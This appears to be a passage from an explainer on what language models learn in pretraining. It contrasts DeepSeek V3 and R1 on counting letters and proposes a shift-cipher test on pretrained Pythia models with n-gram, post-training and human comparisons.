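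Comparing models with the same pretraining is more informative. DeepSeek developed both V3 and the reasoning model R1 from one set of pretrained weights. Kalai and colleagues asked V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The difference must come from post-training, including the habit of writing out steps. But the pretrained weights may well have already supported spelling out a word, so even this comparison does not isolate what the models learned in pretraining.

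### A cleaner test

A better test of the inference would use a model that has only been pretrained, on text that researchers can search, such as one of the Pythia models. A pretrained model has not learned to follow instructions, so a wrong reply might only mean that it continued the prompt as a different kind of document. The researchers would therefore put a few worked examples in the prompt and measure the probability the model gives to the correct continuation.

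The test items should distinguish a general procedure from memorisation and from a bias towards probable sentences. For shift ciphers, the researchers could use strings of random letters, so that knowledge of English doesn't help. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of 4.7 bits per letter, while one that applies the shift correctly has a loss of zero. Plotting the loss for each of the 25 shifts against the shift's frequency in the training text would show whether skill depends on familiarity. If the loss were low only for common shifts, that would suggest the model had memorised a separate 26-entry table for each. A low loss on all the shifts would be better evidence of a general procedure, especially if the model also succeeded when the prompt specified a different shift for every letter.

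Three comparisons would make the results easier to interpret:

- An n-gram model built from the same training text would show how much of the score counting can explain.
- The same network after post-training would show what the later stages added.
- People who had seen the same examples would show whether the effects of familiarity are peculiar to language models.

The researchers should also run the test with and without written-out steps. Even the largest Pythia model is small by current standards, so a failure there would be weak evidence about the leading models. The companies that build those models have the pretrained weights and the training text, so they could run the same test.
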